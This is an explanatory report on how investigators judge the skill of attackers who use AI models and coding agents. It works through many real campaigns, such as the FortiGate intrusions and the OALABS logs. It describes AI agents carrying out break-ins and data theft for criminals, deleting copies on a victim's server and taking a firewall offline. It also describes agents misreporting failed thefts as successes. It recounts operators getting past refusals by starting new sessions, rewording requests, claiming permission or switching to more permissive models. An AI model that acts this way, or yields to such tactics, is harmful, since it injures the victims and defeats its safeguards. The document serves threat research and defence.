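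2. On the victim's computer, the malware creates a new random key for each file and encrypts the file with it.
3. The malware locks each file's key with the public key and stores the locked copy with the file.
4. If the victim pays, the criminals use the private key to recover the file keys, and with them the files.

The criminals are selling the use of the private key. As long as they have it, a victim without backups has a reason to pay.

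Sicarii is a ransomware operation that began advertising for partners in December 2025. Computer Weekly's *Broken decryptor leaves Sicarii ransomware victims adrift* reports what researchers at the security company Halcyon found in its code. Each time the malware runs, it creates a new pair of keys on the victim's computer, encrypts with that pair and then discards the private key. The criminals never receive that key, so any decryption tool they sell won't work. An early victim may still pay for the tool, but later victims have no reason to once this becomes known. Halcyon's Cynthia Kaiser advised against paying the ransom. The group could still threaten to publish stolen data, so the error removes only part of its leverage.

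Halcyon assessed "with moderate confidence" that the developers may have used AI tools, which could have contributed to the mistake. The other evidence of AI use, in Check Point Research's *Sicarii Ransomware* (2026), is the operator's statement that AI tools had helped to build the group's website for leaked data, but this does not show who wrote the encryption.

The evidence of inexperience is stronger, and much of it comes from outside the malware. The main operator asked for "ransomware APKs" (Android app files) in public group chats, where an experienced criminal would have asked privately. A single account had also uploaded about 250 files to VirusTotal, and most appeared to be versions of Sicarii or programs for loading it. One was source code, uploaded in October 2025 under the misspelled name "ransomawre.cs". The account probably belonged to someone close to the development, whose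 uploads gave security companies access to the group's work.

The program may also have discarded the key because the operator was still testing it. Many of the uploaded programs were called Project3.exe, which suggests test builds, and the operator described the first publicly listed victim as "just a test". But he also claimed that three to six earlier victims had paid, and a working business would surely have needed a working decryption tool, so one of his claims was probably false.

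An attacker could also plant a fault as a decoy. Attackers do plant misleading clues, and Schipor and colleagues suspect that "kumar", a common Hindu name found in a folder path inside the Pakistani group's malware, was one. But unlike a false name, a fault that prevents payment loses the attacker the whole ransom, so an attacker would plant such a fault only if the ransom was never the aim.

We can't rule out that Sicarii discarded the key deliberately, because its real purpose may have been destruction. The malware installs a script that wipes the victim's disks when the computer next starts, and Check Point Research suspected that the group's loudly advertised Israeli identity was an act. There is a precedent for such a disguise. In February 2023, according to Unit 42, MuddyWater posed as a ransomware gang called DarkBit to disrupt an Israeli university. Check Point Research did not determine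 who was behind Sicarii.

### When competent programmers make the same mistake

An ordinary bug can make files encrypted by ransomware impossible to recover. Coveware's *Nitrogen Ransomware* (2026) describes malware built from the leaked code of Conti, an older ransomware family. The version for ESXi, which runs many virtual servers on one physical machine, loads the attackers' public key into memory and then stores another value partly on top of it, changing four bytes of the key to zero. The malware encrypts files with this damaged key. Nobody has a matching private key, so neither the victim nor the criminals can recover the files. Coveware attributed the bug to a mistake by the developer and did not blame AI.

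Nitrogen and Sicarii cause the same damage, so an investigator can learn little from the damage alone and more from the kind of error. Nitrogen's design was sound, and its fault was a memory-handling mistake of a kind that experienced programmers also make. Sicarii's design was itself flawed because it left out the step that preserves the private key. Someone who understood why criminals keep that key would be less likely to omit the step, but still could. Check Point Research had analysed Sicarii before Halcyon's finding and judged its ransomware functionality credible, so the fault was not obvious even to professionals.

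VECT, another ransomware operation, is an intermediate case. Check Point Research's *VECT* (2026) found that the malware encrypts four separate pieces of any file larger than 128 kilobytes. Each piece needs its own nonce, a random number needed again for decryption. The program writes all four nonces to the same place in memory, so each one overwrites the last, and it saves only the fourth. The other three pieces cannot be recovered.

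The developers evidently knew that a nonce had to be kept, since smaller files can be decrypted. They may never have noticed the fault, because the ransom note offers victims a trial decryption of up to four small files, which would succeed. But the same fault was in an earlier version, and anyone who tested recovery on a normal-sized database would have found it.

VECT had many other faults. Its Linux and ESXi versions offer fast, medium and secure modes, but all three do the same thing. The Linux version tries to disguise some of its text but applies the same operation twice, which restores the original. An advertisement for VECT named the wrong encryption method. A competent team could make any one of these mistakes, but together they are strong evidence that the developers did not understand their own product well. However, one careless programmer could account for several of them.

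An investigator could reasonably conclude that VECT's developers lacked skill, but whether they used AI is much less certain. The Windows version's checks for analysts' tools never ran, probably because someone had left a setting off when building the program. VECT's list of countries not to attack also included Ukraine, which most ransomware groups had removed from theirs after the Russian invasion of 2022. Check Point Research suggested that either an AI model had reproduced the older convention or the developers had reused old code.

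Some errors expose the attacker without spoiling the attack. OX Security's *Malware-Slop* describes a malicious package on npm, a public collection of JavaScript code, that copied files from victims' computers to GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code. The package's author had left a private GitHub access token in it, which researchers used to trace the stolen files. PC Gamer reports that the researchers suspected the author had used AI to write the code. The token is only weak evidence that the author did not understand the code, because professional developers also leave keys in their programs, and frkoo was searching Android apps for such keys.

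### Common and rare signs compared

In an invented example, novices carried out 600 of 1,000 AI-assisted attacks and other operators carried out 400. Tutorial-style comments appear in 70 percent of the novices' attacks and 35 percent of the others, which makes them a weak sign. Impossible imports, such as "import mimikatz", are rarer but a stronger sign, because they appear in 5 percent of the novices' attacks and only 0.1 percent of the others.

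| | Tutorial-style comments | Impossible imports |
|---|---|---|
| Novices' attacks with the sign | 420 | 30 |
| Other attacks with the sign | 140 | 0.4 |
| Likelihood ratio | 2 | 50 |
| Chance of a novice if the sign is present | 75% | about 99% |
| Chance of a novice if the sign is absent | about 41% | about 59% |

The prior odds are 600 to 400, or 1.5. Finding the comments doubles the odds to 3, which raises the probability only from 60 to 75 percent. Finding an impossible import instead multiplies the prior odds by 50, to 75, which raises the probability to about 99 percent.

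But the import appears in only 30 of the 600 novices' attacks, so an investigator who relied on it would miss the other 570. Not finding it lowers the probability that the operator is a novice only from 60 to 59 percent. The comments are much weaker evidence when present, but they are common enough that not finding them lowers the probability to 41 percent.

The near certainty also depends on the figure of 0.1 percent for other operators. If drafts discarded by hurried experts raised that figure to 1 percent, four of the other operators' attacks would have the sign, the likelihood ratio would fall to 5 and the probability would fall to 88 percent. Such a low rate is hard to measure. At 0.1 percent, researchers would have to examine about 3,000 attacks by competent operators to expect three examples.

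## How do novice operators behave inside a victim's network?

A malware file shows an operator's work at a single moment. An intrusion lasts longer and rarely goes to plan, so its traces can also show what the operator did when a command failed or a target was better defended than expected.

### Amazon's FortiGate case

*AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (Amazon Web Services, 2026) is the fullest public account of how one such operator behaved. A Russian-speaking attacker, probably an individual or small group out for money, broke into more than 600 FortiGate firewalls in over 55 countries between 11 January and 18 February 2026. These firewalls control traffic between an organisation's network and the internet, and many also let employees connect from home.

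The attacker scanned for firewall management pages that owners had left open to the internet, then tried commonly reused passwords on them. Only a weak password protected these pages, and Amazon did not see the attacker exploit any vulnerability in the firewalls. Once in, the attacker copied the firewall's configuration file, which held recoverable passwords and a map of the internal network. Scripts written with AI help then decrypted and sorted the files.

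The attacker used the stolen passwords to connect to victims' internal networks, then ran a custom reconnaissance tool that sorted the networks by size, identified important servers and checked them for known vulnerabilities. At several organisations the attacker took over Active Directory, the Windows system that manages accounts and computers, and copied its entire credential database. In at least one case the most powerful account had a password that was either weak or already in the firewall's file. The attacker also targeted backup servers, which criminals often disable before deploying ransomware so that victims cannot restore their files.

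Amazon could reconstruct the attacker's activity because the attacker had stored attack plans, victims' data and source code unencrypted on a publicly accessible server. Amazon rated the attacker's own technical ability as low to medium, even though the server held so many scripts, in several programming languages, that they would normally suggest a well-resourced development team.

### How Amazon reached its rating

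Some of the evidence came from the reconnaissance tool's code. Its comments only repeated the names of the functions beside them, and its author had put more effort into formatting than functionality. The code also included stand-ins for features already built into the programming language, and their descriptions were blank.

The tool read JSON, a standard text format for structured data, by searching for exact text. In JSON, `"port": 443` and `"port":443` mean the same thing, but an exact search for the first will miss the second. Go and Python, the two languages the attacker used, both come with a JSON reader that handles either form, but the tool didn't use one. Its method was good enough for the attacker's purposes but broke in unusual situations.

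AWS considered these features typical of AI-written code that nobody has refined, so they are mainly evidence of AI use. The fragile parsing is also some evidence that the operator was inexperienced or hadn't read the code, because an experienced programmer who had read it would probably have replaced the parsing. But the experienced group that tested Slopoly also used mediocre code.

The attacker's conduct is better evidence. AI had written attack plans with step-by-step instructions, time estimates and expected success rates. The commands were technically accurate, but the attacker struggled whenever a network differed from the plan. The attacker's notes record repeated failures to exploit several published vulnerabilities, one of them from 2019. Some targets had installed the patch, others had closed the necessary port, and some ran an operating system version that was not vulnerable.

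Amazon concluded that the FortiGate attacker could not compile custom exploits, work out why an exploit had failed or improvise when the standard approach did not work. An exploit is a program that takes advantage of a vulnerability, and researchers often publish exploits as source code that users must compile and adjust. In 2017, Nexus Zeta had asked a forum for help with compiling. The FortiGate attacker had at least two commercial AI services to ask, but they evidently did not solve the problem. The Record's *Russian-speaking hackers used gen AI tools to compromise 600 firewalls, Amazon says* notes that Amazon did not name the services, so outsiders cannot tell how capable the models were.

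The attacker used one service for most of the planning and programming and turned to a second when stuck inside a particular network. Once, the attacker gave the second service the complete layout of a victim's network, including working passwords, and asked for a plan to reach further systems. The attacker did this after failing to reach those systems with the tools at hand, whereas a skilled intruder might do it to save time.

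When a target was well defended, the attacker moved on to an easier one. AWS took this as a sign that the attacker's advantage was scale rather than skill. This behavior alone would be weak evidence, since an expert with hundreds of other firewalls to choose from would also have little reason to spend a week on a difficult one. The failed exploits strengthen AWS's interpretation because they show that the attacker had tried to get further and could not.

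The attacker also used AI for operational reporting, so a model may have written the assessment in the notes that one victim's key systems were "well-protected". The failures still happened, but the wording cannot show how well the attacker understood them.

Amazon learned so much about the campaign because the attackers left their server public, which was a serious lapse in operational security. Equally unskilled attackers who protected their servers would be much harder to study, so this mistake is probably less common among novices than the published cases suggest.

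### A script with a placeholder left in it

*Analyzing AI-Augmented Network Enumeration*, by the security company Huntress, describes an intrusion on 3 June 2026 in which an attacker used stolen credentials to take remote control of a Windows server. Within minutes the attacker ran a PowerShell script called Untitled1.ps1. Windows can log the text of PowerShell scripts as they run, so Huntress was able to rebuild the whole script from the victim's records.

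The script listed the network's users, computers and groups, and did not conceal its activity. Its title was "100% Working AD Information Gathering Script - FULLY FIXED", where AD stands for Active Directory. Huntress thinks the attacker had pasted error messages back into a chatbot until a version worked. The script had five ways of finding the Active Directory server, although a person would normally pick one or two. It printed messages in four colours and finished by writing an illustrated web page about the stolen information, which would be of little use to an attacker.

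Security Affairs' *Attacker Used AI to Build Custom PowerShell Recon Malware* also treats the filename as a sign that the attacker copied the code from a chat window. But the PowerShell editor that comes with Windows gives new files the same name, so the filename shows only that nobody renamed the script.

The last of the five methods used a fixed server name, and the attacker had left the model's example name in place. Huntress concluded that the attacker had copied the code blindly. But the script would use that name only if the other four methods failed, so the mistake may have made no difference. The missing address in the Pakistani group's password stealer was a clearer case.

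The rest of the intrusion looks practised. About half an hour after running the script, the attacker brought in s5cmd, a legitimate program for moving files to and from Amazon's cloud storage. Huntress often sees criminals use it to steal data. The attacker then used a known hacking tool to search for more shared folders, excluding the common administrative ones. Huntress described the intrusion as a familiar smash-and-grab attack with AI added.

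These traces might come from someone who had learned the routine but could not write PowerShell, or from an experienced criminal who saw no point in reading a script that would be used once. The noise is not enough to tell them apart, because anyone planning to steal the data and leave within hours has less need to be quiet.

### Gambit's three campaigns

In August 2026 the security company Gambit described three unrelated attackers who used AI coding assistants. According to Help Net Security's *Attackers turn to AI for help identifying files worth stealing*, the first was a suspected ransomware operator who used Claude Code in intrusions at six organisations in late June. Gambit linked this operator, with medium confidence, to The Gentlemen, a ransomware service that criminals can rent.

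The operator left much of the judgement to Claude. At one victim, the operator asked which databases mattered most, and Claude ranked the production database and the store of client documents highest. Claude then made compressed copies of two databases, sent one to the operator and deleted that copy from the victim's server. In another intrusion, Claude refused to continue, but the operator got it to resume in a new session.

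Asking which databases matter is weak evidence of inexperience, since even an expert is unfamiliar with a company's internal systems. An incident at an Australian energy utility is more revealing. Claude tried to change a firewall's settings through the firewall's programming interface. When that failed, it downloaded the configuration, edited it and uploaded it again, after which the firewall became unreachable.

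An intruder who wants to stay hidden has good reason not to risk an outage that the victim's staff will investigate. But the agent made a poor decision while recovering from an error, and the operator either approved it or was not watching closely enough to stop it. The victim's records would show only the faulty change, which the operator may not have known about. The AI-assisted work also left descriptions of the reconnaissance and other revealing labels on victims' systems.

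Gambit's second case, Zerofot, was an operation that collected passwords and access keys. Its operator used Codex and Claude Code to build a scanner that searched the internet for files exposed by mistake, then tested any keys it found. Between 5 April and 23 May 2026 it collected 2,975 working credentials from 1,742 machines.

The third, RAGE, was an attack framework that AI appears to have written. It could attack eight kinds of server software and install programs that mine cryptocurrency. A DeepSeek model advised the operator on running the resulting botnet. In one case the operator found keys to a victim's Amazon cloud account in an exposed database, entered the account and used more scripts to search it for other credentials.

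Zerofot and RAGE reached many machines but mostly gained only shallow access, which suited their purposes. A person collecting exposed keys does not need to break into a well-defended network, so shallow access is weak evidence of whether that person could have done it.

### Which parts of the pattern point to a novice?

The FortiGate attacker had wide reach but little depth, recovered poorly from failure, and had more kinds of tools than they knew how to use. The Gambit and Huntress cases show parts of the same pattern, but some parts are much better evidence than others.

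Wide reach is poor evidence of an operator's skill level, as a comparison with a more experienced attacker shows. The Hacker News' *CyberStrikeAI Uses 44 AI Agents to Automate Hacking Operations Against Japan Targets* (2026) describes three servers that attackers had left exposed and the security company TrendAI examined. One belonged to an operator who ran at least six campaigns between January and October 2026. The operator attacked internet-facing devices made by Cisco, Citrix, F5 and Yamaha, using published vulnerabilities, management functions, and passwords found in configuration files.

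This case looks much like the FortiGate campaign, but TrendAI judged the operator to be experienced, with established routines for automating work and keeping evidence. It found that AI had only helped to develop tools and scripts. This operator had also left a server open to the internet, so neither opportunistic targeting nor an exposed server is enough to distinguish them from Amazon's attacker with much confidence.

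Poor recovery from failure is the most useful sign of a novice operator. When an exploit does not work, a competent operator can usually find out why and change something relevant, whereas a novice can only repeat it, ask the AI for another plan or leave. An investigator needs to see enough failures to tell these responses apart, because a single failed attempt against a patched server looks the same whoever made it.

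The mismatch between tools and ability is harder to observe, because each victim sees only the tools the attacker used on its own network. Amazon could see the mismatch by comparing a large toolkit with the attacker's notes on many targets. In the same campaign, a poorly defended organisation might have seen an intruder take over its Active Directory with correct commands, while a well-defended one would have seen only a few failed attempts. Neither would have had much evidence that the attacker was a novice.

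### When an agent fixes its own mistakes

Even the most useful part of the pattern depends on a person handling the failures, but a coding agent can read an error message, change the command and retry without asking anyone.

SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026) describes an attacker who broke into an organisation's cloud systems and assembled a group of AI agents from a coding chatbot, a prompt and written instructions. Google suspects the attacker was after money. The agents obtained thousands of credentials in under six hours. They dealt with technical problems and switched between internet addresses without an operator's help. Kelli Vanderlee, an analyst at Google, told Information Age (*Google uncovers AI hacks with no human input*, 2026) that agents now explore several ways of attacking a target and troubleshoot errors within seconds or minutes.

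Repeating a failed command could be much weaker evidence of a novice when AI agents type the commands, as an example with invented numbers illustrates. Suppose that one operator in five is a novice, and that 40 percent of novices who type their own commands keep repeating one that fails, compared with 10 percent of other operators. Seeing such repetition then raises the probability of a novice from 20 to 50 percent (a likelihood ratio of 4). If agents type the commands for everyone, the same repetition might appear in 6 percent of novices' intrusions and 5 percent of the others, and would raise the probability only to about 23 percent.

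*GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (Google Threat Intelligence Group, 2026), published in November, describes attackers moving from simple prompting to systems of several agents. *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) details one such system, which Google named exploit_agent. It compares the code of widely used software before and after a security patch, works out which vulnerability the patch fixed, writes an exploit and runs it. Google believes this was the first time attackers had automated the whole process.

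Finding a vulnerability by comparing two versions of a program used to be specialist work. Someone who had only switched on exploit_agent could now leave a record of a working exploit in a victim's logs soon after a patch came out, and an investigator might reasonably infer a skilled attacker from that record. That person need not have built exploit_agent, just as Mafiaboy did not write the program that flooded Yahoo. A configuration file contained an instruction, in Russian, to enter access keys there and not in a chat. A developer could have written it for customers, or a model could have written it for the person using it.

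Automated attacks still make many mistakes, and Otto reports that they give up stealth for speed and leave noisy traces. After developers patched two vulnerabilities in PHP, a programming language used by many websites, on 21 October, hundreds of supposed exploits appeared within days. Most did not work, and AI had probably written them. A run of broken exploits in a victim's network may come from a model whose operator never checks individual attempts. An expert who tries hundreds of exploits automatically may not check them either.

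### What the operators' own systems showed

Two investigations in the autumn of 2026 looked at agent-run attacks from the operators' side. Check Point's *Inside ARTEX* (2026) examined ARTEX, an open-source tool that uses AI agents to test networks for weaknesses. Criminals have increasingly adopted it. The company found 2,557 systems that hosted or had hosted ARTEX, and 1,608 of them were live and publicly accessible.

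Ten of these systems exposed their full databases, including the operators' instructions and the agents' steps. Gibson (2026), in *How autonomous agents are being carrying out attacks*, summarises what Check Point found in them. Operators generally set a goal, then checked progress or occasionally changed the priorities. One operator had to step in after Anthropic's Opus 5.5 blocked some of the work, and switched to more permissive Chinese models.

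In one campaign to steal cryptocurrency, the operator set 292 goals and gave no further instructions. The agents produced 400,791 messages, about 1,370 for each goal, and reported 230 findings. Across the campaigns Check Point studied, agents gained control of servers and found cloud credentials. In one case they devised and carried out a supply-chain attack, which reaches a target through a supplier or software it relies on. Pedro Drimel Nato of Check Point said that operators "mostly check progress" while agents do such work (quoted in Mousicos, 2026, *AI is Handling Cyber Attacks for Criminals*).

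The cryptocurrency campaign earned nothing. Gibson reports that the agents sometimes mistook a successful response from a program for a successful theft, though such a response may mean only that the other computer had processed a request. Anyone who understood how cryptocurrency moves could have checked whether the money had arrived, but the operator never told the agents to correct the mistake.

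This is some evidence that the operator did not understand the results, though the operator may not have read them and simply left the agents running. Check Point found this evidence in the operator's database. The victims' logs could have recorded successful break-ins without showing that the agents had misunderstood what they had achieved.

TrendAI's investigation shows that agents can also produce traces that look like discipline. One of the servers it examined ran CyberStrikeAI, an open-source tool that divided the work among 44 agents. Over a short period in October 2026, the agents tested at least 19 organisations for weaknesses, at least 16 of them in Japan. The server held a report in the same format and an index of the evidence for every organisation tested.

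Organised records were one sign that the operator of the six campaigns was experienced. In the CyberStrikeAI case, TrendAI attributed such records to the software, according to The Hacker News. An investigator who found only the records could easily credit the operator with organisation that came from the tool.

TrendAI's remaining case fell between these two. A person led the attack and used a model to speed up planning and programming. In one intrusion over 24 days in August and September, the attacker got in through a mapping server that still had its default password and took land records, email and Windows credentials. Summarizing all three cases, TrendAI wrote that "the work still consists of looking for unlocked doors".

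An operator's lack of skill may be hardest to see when the agent does most of the work. The amateur who broke into 14 companies often gave vague instructions and relied on the agent to plan and carry out the next steps, according to VPN Central's *Hackers Used Claude and Codex Agents in Real-World Exploitation*. An expert could also give a short instruction, because the agent needs no more, and the victim would see the resulting commands in both cases. Traps that expose agents could show that an agent issued the commands, but not how much its operator knew.

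Many people could now leave nearly identical traces. The Hacker News' *ARTEX Was Taken Down But 7,596 New Consoles Showed Up Anyway* (2026) reports that researchers had counted 8,427 exposed ARTEX control panels by December, 7,596 of which first appeared after the tool's removal from GitHub. They counted internet addresses, so one operator could account for several, and some may belong to legitimate security testers. Investigators face the same difficulty as with the Honeynet Project's intruders, because ARTEX users can type any goal and victims do not see what they typed.

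## What do coding agents record about the attacker who uses them?

A coding agent's files often show what the operator wanted and how much of the attack they understood, because the agent saves the conversation that led to the commands. The victim's logs may not show this, even if they record every command.

Suppose someone asks an agent to sort a folder of photographs by date. The agent writes and runs a program, which fails because some photographs have no date, so it changes the program and tries again. Anyone who later finds the program sees only the final version, but the session log also contains the request, the failed attempt, the error and anything the user typed in response. Asking what the error meant would show that the user did not understand it, while telling the agent to use the day the file was created instead would show that they understood the problem.

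Investigators can use an attacker's session log to answer questions that the malware leaves open. For example, if TuxBot's developer had asked the agent about the password code, the question might have shown whether the developer had failed to read the code or failed to understand it.

### What an agent stores

*Blacklight* (Kramer, 2026) surveys the files that four coding agents (Codex, Claude Code, Cursor and Google's Antigravity command-line tool) keep on the machines where they run. Kramer works for SpecterOps, a security company that simulates attacks for its clients, and wrote the survey to help people who run these simulations find useful files and to help defenders protect them. The same files are useful to someone investigating an attacker's machine. The table lists the main kinds of file and how an investigator could use each.

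| Files | What they can contain | Possible use to an investigator |
|---|---|---|
| Session transcripts | Requests, replies, commands, code and error messages | What the operator asked, accepted or corrected |
| Session indexes | Names, times and message counts of sessions | When the operator worked, and on what |
| Project records | Folder locations, project names and plans | Which tools and targets the operator had |
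| Settings and permissions | Chosen models, trusted folders and commands that need no approval | How closely the operator supervised the agent |
| Login files | Access tokens, account details and email addresses | Which provider may hold more records |
| Connections to other services | Addresses and login details for databases, code stores and cloud accounts | What else the agent could reach |

According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code stores its transcripts as unencrypted plain text. They include whatever passes through the agent's tools, such as the contents of a file it reads. Anyone who obtains the files can read them without the provider's help. By default, Claude Code deletes transcripts after 30 days, so an investigator who arrives late may find only the most recent month.

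Claude Code also reads standing instructions from files that users can write, and it keeps memory files between sessions. These files can show what an operator knew before a conversation began. But an agent can also write or edit them, so a well-organised instruction file is weaker evidence of skill than a correction the operator typed.

The transcripts need similar care, because most of the technical language in them comes from the agent. Kramer's analysis program at first mistook the agent's messages for a person's, which inflated the message count for Claude. An investigator who made that mistake with an attacker's log would credit the attacker with the agent's knowledge.

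### A thousand sessions on a hijacked server

OALABS Research's *Captured Logs Reveal Hackers Using Claude and Codex to Breach Companies* describes the most detailed public case. In June 2026, a friend of the malware researchers at OALABS discovered that someone had broken into the friend's server and was using it to attack other organisations. The friend copied the attacker's working folder before cleaning the machine. The attacker had been running Claude Code and, less often, Codex on the server, so the folder contained the logs of more than 1,000 sessions. The researchers had Claude write a program to sort the logs because there were too many to analyse by hand. The logs and the other files in the folder documented breaches of at least 14 companies.

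Ahmed (2026) suggests in *AI Let An Amateur Hacker Breach 14 Companies With Incredibly Simple Prompts* that the attacker worked from other people's servers to make himself harder to trace. If so, the precaution backfired, because it left all his records on a machine whose owner could copy them.

Most of the attacker's prompts were short and vague. Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies* gives the example "recon this" (short for reconnaissance). Claude would then look for the target's internet-facing services, identify possible vulnerabilities, write code to exploit them, check that it had got in, and collect passwords and data. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, reports that the researchers were surprised at "how little the attacker needed to provide to get meaningful results".

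The phrase "recon this" is weak evidence of a novice by itself, because an expert who trusted the agent could also type it. flyingpenguin's *Mythos Buster* quotes a prompt that is stronger evidence. Before Claude wrote its report, the attacker asked it, "does an attaker has a chance of getting a shell". A shell lets an intruder type commands on the victim's machine, and the attacker left Claude to decide whether a weakness would provide one, which is a central part of an intruder's job. The spelling isn't evidence of inexperience, since he may have typed fast or not been writing in his first language.

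After each successful break-in, Claude wrote a document headed "PENTEST-REPORT", describing how it had gained access and estimating what the stolen data was worth. (A pentest, or penetration test, is a simulated attack the target has agreed to.) In one session, Claude wrote a report called "Goldmine" that ranked several victims by their likely value. Anyone who found only these reports could have taken the attacker for a methodical professional. Similarly, an investigator could have credited the CyberStrikeAI operator with the records the software produced.

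The attacker also needed advice on how to profit from what he had stolen. Claude and Codex blocked him more often over this than over the break-ins, but he eventually got a list of options that included extortion and selling the data. The logs contain no sign that he made money. His need for advice resembles the FunkSec member's question about what hackers do with leaked data, and suggests he was inexperienced in crime as well as programming.

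Across all the sessions, Claude recorded nine policy violations and Codex one. The attacker got past them by rewording the request and claiming to have permission, so the guardrails hardly slowed him down. This count leaves out some refusals. VPNCentral reports that Codex also turned down several requests, including one to scan live targets without authorisation and one to print an access key. The violations are poor evidence of criminal intent, because OALABS's researchers set off several themselves while building their log-sorting program.

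The models involved were Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2-Codex, which OALABS described as at least a generation behind the best available in June.

### Whose sessions were they?

The attacker had copied Claude Code, with its old sessions, onto the server from another machine. OALABS sorted the sessions by date and found that the earlier ones belonged to a software developer who had used Claude for website design and other harmless projects. The developer's server was compromised on 2 February 2026, and two weeks later the attacker copied everything on it to a machine he controlled. The logs recorded the theft because the attacker had used Claude to help carry it out.

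He seems to have done this regularly. Help Net Security reports that his folder held archives of other stolen Claude installations. Some of the sessions that OALABS recovered came from projects several months old, so transcripts can evidently outlast the 30-day default.

When an attacker uses a coding agent installation stolen from a developer, one folder can hold both people's prompts, which makes the attacker's skill harder to judge. An investigator who did not separate the sessions could mistake the developer's competent questions about web design for the attacker's and conclude that the attacker could program. Anthropic may have had the same difficulty if the attacker's requests reached it through the developer's account.

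The mixture matters even more when a log contains personal details. The attacker asked Claude to help edit his CV, which gave his full name, location and education. A CV in a stolen Claude folder could just as easily have belonged to the installation's first owner. But the attacker later confirmed his home internet address to the agent while investigating a possible break-in on one of his own machines. The researchers concluded from this and other evidence that he was a young man in Addis Ababa. flyingpenguin adds that his hours of activity matched business hours there, though they would also match business hours in much of East Africa.

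There is strong evidence that the attacker was a novice at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, because the logs show Claude repeatedly doing that work with almost no technical guidance. He was more capable at ordinary system administration. He routinely moved a complete agent installation from one server to another, ran it remotely and kept spare copies, though Claude may have helped him with this too.

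### Questions, corrections and delegation

Cisco Talos's study, published in August 2026, covers many more operators in less detail. Its analysts judged ability largely from the questions each operator asked, the mistakes they noticed and the work they handed over.

One operator wanted a program for distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attacks, in which many machines send traffic to a server until it stops responding. The operator knew what the program should do but left all the programming to the model, and asked questions that showed little understanding of how the code worked. When the program malfunctioned, the operator described symptoms, complaining that the bots were not connecting properly and that the file was too big for the server. A programmer who understood the code would more likely have suggested a cause or asked about a particular function.

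The same operator told the model to "remove the auth part", meaning the check on who can connect. Talos does not explain what the check protected, so removing it could have been a mistake or a reasonable simplification.

By this time the operator appeared to control nearly 2,000 Android televisions. The model had already written a basic version of the program, but it had begun to object, and the operator now had to persuade it again before each repair. Many good programmers ask a model for a first draft, but an operator who could repair the code would not have needed to keep persuading the model. The repeated persuasion is therefore better evidence of a novice than the original request to write the program.

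In another set of 64 sessions, a Brazilian Portuguese speaker tested websites for weaknesses. Some of the work looked like legitimate consultancy, but the operator also tried passwords on a server they had acknowledged did not belong to the target. They were comfortable with common testing tools and knew the logic of several kinds of attack, yet they repeatedly asked how to run code the AI had written and wanted basic explanations of things like cookies.

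Direct questions like these are probably the best evidence of ignorance in a log, but they go out of date quickly. The agent's answer may teach the operator what they didn't know, and someone who asks how to run a program in March may be able to do it without help by May. An investigator with months of sessions can check whether the operator keeps asking the same questions.

An operator's corrections are evidence of knowledge, because they have to know roughly what a right answer looks like to recognise a wrong one. The bulk-email operator could recognise wrong delivery figures. His platform could hold tens of millions of contact records, and it sent real messages to old addresses to find out which still worked. He challenged a report that showed 2,050 messages sent and 2,050 delivered, because a list of that age would almost certainly contain some dead addresses. He also asked the agent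 to reconstruct who had changed what and when. The agent spent much of its time on faults that its own earlier changes had caused.

The operator's messages failed DKIM checks throughout the recorded period. DKIM is a digital signature that a mail server adds to each message so that the company receiving it can check where it came from. Google recorded a pass rate of 0.0 percent each day, and Gmail eventually began to limit his mail because of it. Signing messages is a basic part of running a mail system, so the failure counts somewhat against the high rating that Talos gave him for that skill. But he may have known what was wrong and been unable to get the agent to fix it, in which case the failure reflects on his programming, which Talos already rated much lower.

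Delegation is the weakest of the three kinds of evidence, because a busy expert might delegate as much as an operator who lacks understanding. The bulk-email operator gave orders as brief as "u do it". In two long sessions, a Chinese-speaking operator supplied a goal and occasional hints while the agent carried out more than 4,200 actions.

Two people who looked for vulnerabilities to earn rewards from companies illustrate the difficulty. The first, apparently a legitimate researcher, used an instruction file that listed the permitted targets, the types of flaw that did not qualify, the payment for each level of severity and the evidence to save. The agent then did most of the work and catalogued more than 40 findings. The second demanded critical flaws of every kind at once and urged the model to "be creative", without suggesting where to look.

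Both delegated nearly everything, but the first had used an instruction file to tell the agent in advance what would count as a useful result. Someone who read only the prompts could badly underestimate that researcher.

### One operator, several skill levels

A French-speaking operator used AI to turn published research on React2Shell, a vulnerability in software that runs many websites, into an automated system for breaking in and stealing passwords and access keys. Talos had the instruction and settings files that the operator had prepared for the agent, along with the tools, their logs and the stolen data, but none of the operator's conversations with the agent.

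The code mislabelled vulnerabilities, detected them unreliably and contained features that did not work as described. Such errors also appear in AI-written malware whose operators never checked it. But the operator also prepared a list of 9,180 targets, ran fast scanners against it, organised the results and, judging from the filenames, took data from 54 systems. The settings let the agent run 121 kinds of command without asking permission, including some that tested stolen keys against the services they opened. This makes it less likely that the operator was reviewing each step.

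Talos rated this attacker a novice-to-intermediate software developer and an intermediate operator of systems and attacks. Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026) accurately reported the developer rating but omitted the operator rating, so a reader could easily take the former as a rating of the whole attack.

Talos had no conversation to examine, so it could not tell whether the operator had noticed the wrong labels or asked for better ones. It judged the operator's programming from the code alone, which makes that judgement less certain than its judgement of the bulk-email operator.

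Exploiting React2Shell with an agent's help does not by itself show how skilled an attacker is. The DFIR Report's *Bissa Scanner Exposed* (2026) describes another server whose operator used Claude Code and a second agent, OpenClaw, in attacks on the same vulnerability. That operator scanned millions of targets, confirmed more than 900 successful break-ins, sorted the access by priority and checked that the stolen data was valid. Deciding which victims to prioritise takes judgement that the vaguest prompts in the OALABS case did not show.

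Talos gave separate ratings for different skills in four of its cases.

| Operator | Stronger skill | Programming |
|---|---|---|
| Bulk-email operator | Running mail systems: intermediate to advanced | Novice to intermediate |
| French-speaking credential thief | Running systems and attacks: intermediate | Novice to intermediate |
| Turkish-speaking cryptocurrency miner | Running servers and mining operations: intermediate | Novice to intermediate |
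| Brazilian website tester | Security testing: junior to intermediate | Less experienced than in security |

Programming is the weaker skill in every row. This may partly reflect the source of the evidence, because people use coding agents mainly for programming and ask for the most help where they are weakest. An operator who could program well but knew nothing about email might ask few programming questions and never reveal their ignorance of email.

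A log of an attacker's AI use may not explain the attack, as the miner's case shows. This operator logged in to file-sharing programs that had default or weak passwords and used the machines to mine cryptocurrency, with as many as 582 mining at once. In the recovered conversations, the operator asked AI to repair servers and login systems, but none of the conversations connected AI to the mining software. Those requests concerned a different project, so they are not evidence about the mining software.

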